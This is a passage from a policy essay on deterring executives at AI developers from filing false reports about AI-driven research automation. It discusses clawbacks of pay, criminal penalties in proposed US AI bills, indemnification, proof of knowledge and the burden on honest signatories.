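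The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, is closer to misreporting. In 2019 he approved a letter telling the regulator that he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Emails from his previous employer showed otherwise. A tribunal upheld his ban from senior financial jobs in 2025 and set his fine at about £1.1 million. Barclays had already said he would lose bonuses and share awards worth £17.8 million, about 16 times the fine.

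In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individuals' behaviour, though firms have a reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. The regime's statements of responsibility, which record what each senior manager is responsible for, would be worth copying even without large fines. An investigator would know whom to question first if one named person at an AI developer were responsible for computing logs and another for human review.

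### Taking back pay

Companies already hold much of what their executives hope to earn, so withholding it avoids the difficulty of collecting a fine. If the large developer paid its manager a $5 million bonus every year but held each one back for four years, $20 million would normally be at stake. The manager would forfeit all of it after a proven lie, which is exactly the penalty the manager needs to face. The large developer's founder could leave $800 million of shares in escrow, which would cost much less than a cash bond because the founder would still earn a return on them.

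Existing American rules for recovering executives' pay are too narrow to cover most false automation figures, because they apply when a company has to correct its financial accounts, which such a figure would seldom require. The older rule, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, doesn't require proof that the executive did anything wrong. In 2009 the securities regulator sued Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, to recover $4 million in pay without accusing him of taking part in the company's fraud. He returned $2.8 million. In the largest early case, William McGuire of the insurer UnitedHealth agreed in 2007 to a $468 million settlement over backdated share options, most of it in pay that he gave back.

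Lilian Chan and colleagues (2012) found that companies that voluntarily adopted pay-recovery policies had to correct their accounts less often afterward. These companies may already have been trying to improve, so some of the change might have happened anyway. In a later study, the same researchers found that the companies relied more on changing their actual spending to reach profit targets, as other companies had after Sarbanes-Oxley.

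An executive can lose far more money through forfeited pay than through a criminal fine, as happened at Wells Fargo. Carrie Tolstedt ran the division whose staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, over a document for the bank's regulator that left out how many employees had lost their jobs because of the practice. The judge gave her probation and a $100,000 fine. The bank had already taken back more than $60 million of her pay, and she separately paid a $17 million civil penalty.

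Forfeiture requires a board that is willing to enforce it, and a founder who controls the board is unlikely to forfeit their own shares. An independent trustee should therefore hold the shares and release them only when the regulator agrees.

### The criminal penalties before Congress

Two American proposals from September 2026 would make some AI-related conduct punishable by prison, but neither is mainly about false reports. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards existed. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, containment or logging, and for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. The bill would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory.

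The summary of Khanna's bill lists no separate offence of false reporting. The ban on disabling logs comes closest, since the logs would expose many false reports. But an executive who left the logs running and sent the agency a false total would not violate that ban. The resident auditors might do more to keep reports honest than the criminal penalties, because they would make it easier to find a mismatch between the logs and the reported total.

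The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, goes further. It would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new department had set rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies would then need a charter. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or circumvent the bans, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The summary doesn't mention false reports either, although a prosecutor could argue that lying to the department circumvented a ban.

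The bill would also ban systems that could "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Reason, which opposes the bill, notes that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that today's models would qualify under the sponsors' own description. An executive who honestly reported high automation might then be confessing to a crime and could expect punishment, while lying would carry only a 25% chance of it. Long prison sentences for the research therefore make misreporting more attractive unless the law protects people who disclose it. Individuals could also refuse to sign by invoking their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

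The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Casar has since suggested a narrower bill on self-improving AI for the next Congress. Other proposals punish only companies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one such proposal, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

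Section 1001, the federal false-statement law, already allows up to five years in prison for a person who lies to a federal agency, but federal law imposes no duty to report. As Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would authorize federal evaluators to request developers' figures on AI-driven development, including work that no human had reviewed. A deliberately false answer could then be a crime under Section 1001, without any new criminal penalty.

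### Who ends up paying

Companies often pay their executives' legal bills and settlements. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows this if the executive acted in good faith. An executive who knowingly lied shouldn't qualify, but most cases settle before a court decides what the executive knew. Insurance for directors and officers usually excludes deliberate fraud too, but only after a final judgment, so an executive who settles can stay covered.

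As a result, few directors pay anything themselves. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money. Fairfax (2011), in *On the Sufficiency of Corporate Regulation*, argues that corporate law has in effect removed personal liability as a way to influence how companies behave.

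Protecting executives from personal liability may make companies' reporting less accurate. In 2001, Nevada sharply reduced the liability of directors and officers. Michal Barzuza and David Smith (2014) found that companies registered there were 30–40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. The law didn't necessarily cause this difference, because companies choose where to register, and those with something to hide may prefer Nevada.

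A reporting law can forbid these arrangements. American exchange rules don't let companies reimburse executives for pay they must return, and British rules stop financial firms from paying their managers' regulatory fines. A company could still raise everyone's salary to make up for the risk, but that wouldn't weaken deterrence, because managers would keep the higher salary whether or not their reports were true. A payment cancels the penalty only if it depends on the manager being fined or signing a false report, and nobody can insure against serving a prison sentence.

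### Proving who knew

The calculations so far assume a 25% chance of punishing the individual, but proving that a company's report was false doesn't show who knew it was false. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, found that American prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the 306 settlements they made with companies between 2001 and 2014. If a third of proven misreports led to a personal conviction, the manager's chance of punishment would fall to about 8%. The penalty needed for the manager would rise from $20 million to $60 million, and for the founder from $800 million to $2.4 billion.

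Legislators can reduce what prosecutors have to prove. They could reserve prison for knowing lies and let the regulator impose fines or recover pay when a signatory was reckless, for example by signing without asking how the company had arrived at a surprisingly low figure. Britain already makes it a crime to mislead a financial regulator knowingly or recklessly, although the penalty is only a fine. The law could also require companies to pass internal objections to the signatories in writing, which would make it harder for signatories to claim later that nobody had told them about the problem.

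Colleagues are another source of proof. If six people know about a lie and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of detection rises from 25% to 45%, and the penalty the manager needs to face falls to about $11 million. In practice the chances are not independent, because frightened colleagues tend to stay silent together. Giving the first person who comes forward immunity from prosecution would help, especially if that person is a junior engineer who followed orders.

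A company may respond by having someone unimportant sign the report. If the head of compliance signs and the founder never opens it, the regulator can punish only a person who gained almost nothing from the misreporting. The law should require the chief executive and the head of research to sign, whatever titles the company gives them. They could still ask subordinates to vouch for parts of the report, as executives do under Sarbanes-Oxley, but this should not excuse them. Courts can't do much about managers who stay abroad, as several from Takata and Volkswagen did.

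### Honest executives

At the earlier rate of one wrongful finding per 20 honest reports, a $20 million penalty would cost an honest manager an average of $1 million per report, or $4 million a year, which is most of the manager's bonus. The manager might report more automation than there is, attach pages of qualifications to every number, or stop asking questions whose answers would have to go into the report.

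Signatories could avoid much of this if the law let them give ranges for uncertain metrics and correct honest errors without penalty. They would have less protection if they chose a range they knew excluded the most likely figure.

Good managers may also decide that the job isn't worth the risk. S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Meisner Nielsen (2021) found that the threat of personal liability deterred people in India from serving as independent directors. Such directors earn little from the role and know less about the company than its managers do, so AI executives with large shareholdings would probably be harder to deter. A developer could also pay signatories more. An extra $4 million a year for each of two people would be trivial for a company with annual sales of $50 billion, but it would be 4% of sales at the small developer.

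The risk is also greater for people who intend to lie, so some of the candidates who turn the job down will be the ones the rule is meant to keep out. But if executives were often wrongly found liable, careful people would leave first, because they would be the ones who checked the details of the rule.
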